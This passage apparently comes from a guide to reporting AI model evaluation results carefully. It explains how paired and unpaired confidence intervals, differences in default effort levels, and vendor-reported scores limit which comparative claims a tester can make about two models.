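If the paired interval for similar questions had excluded zero, the tester could write "At default settings, B scores higher than A on questions of this kind." Writing "B is more capable" or "B reasons better" would still go too far, since A's lower default effort level could account for the gap. Any claim about a different effort level would also go too far.

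A tester who didn't keep the results for each question has to use the unpaired interval, which runs from about −5 to +11 points. The tester can then claim only that B scored three points higher in this test, and that chance could explain the difference.

If one of the scores comes from a company's announcement or a leaderboard, the tester should say so in the sentence that reports it, and should not write that one model "beats" the other. For example, the tester could write, "Model B averaged 73.0% in our three runs; Model A's developer reports 70.0%, at an effort level it does not state."
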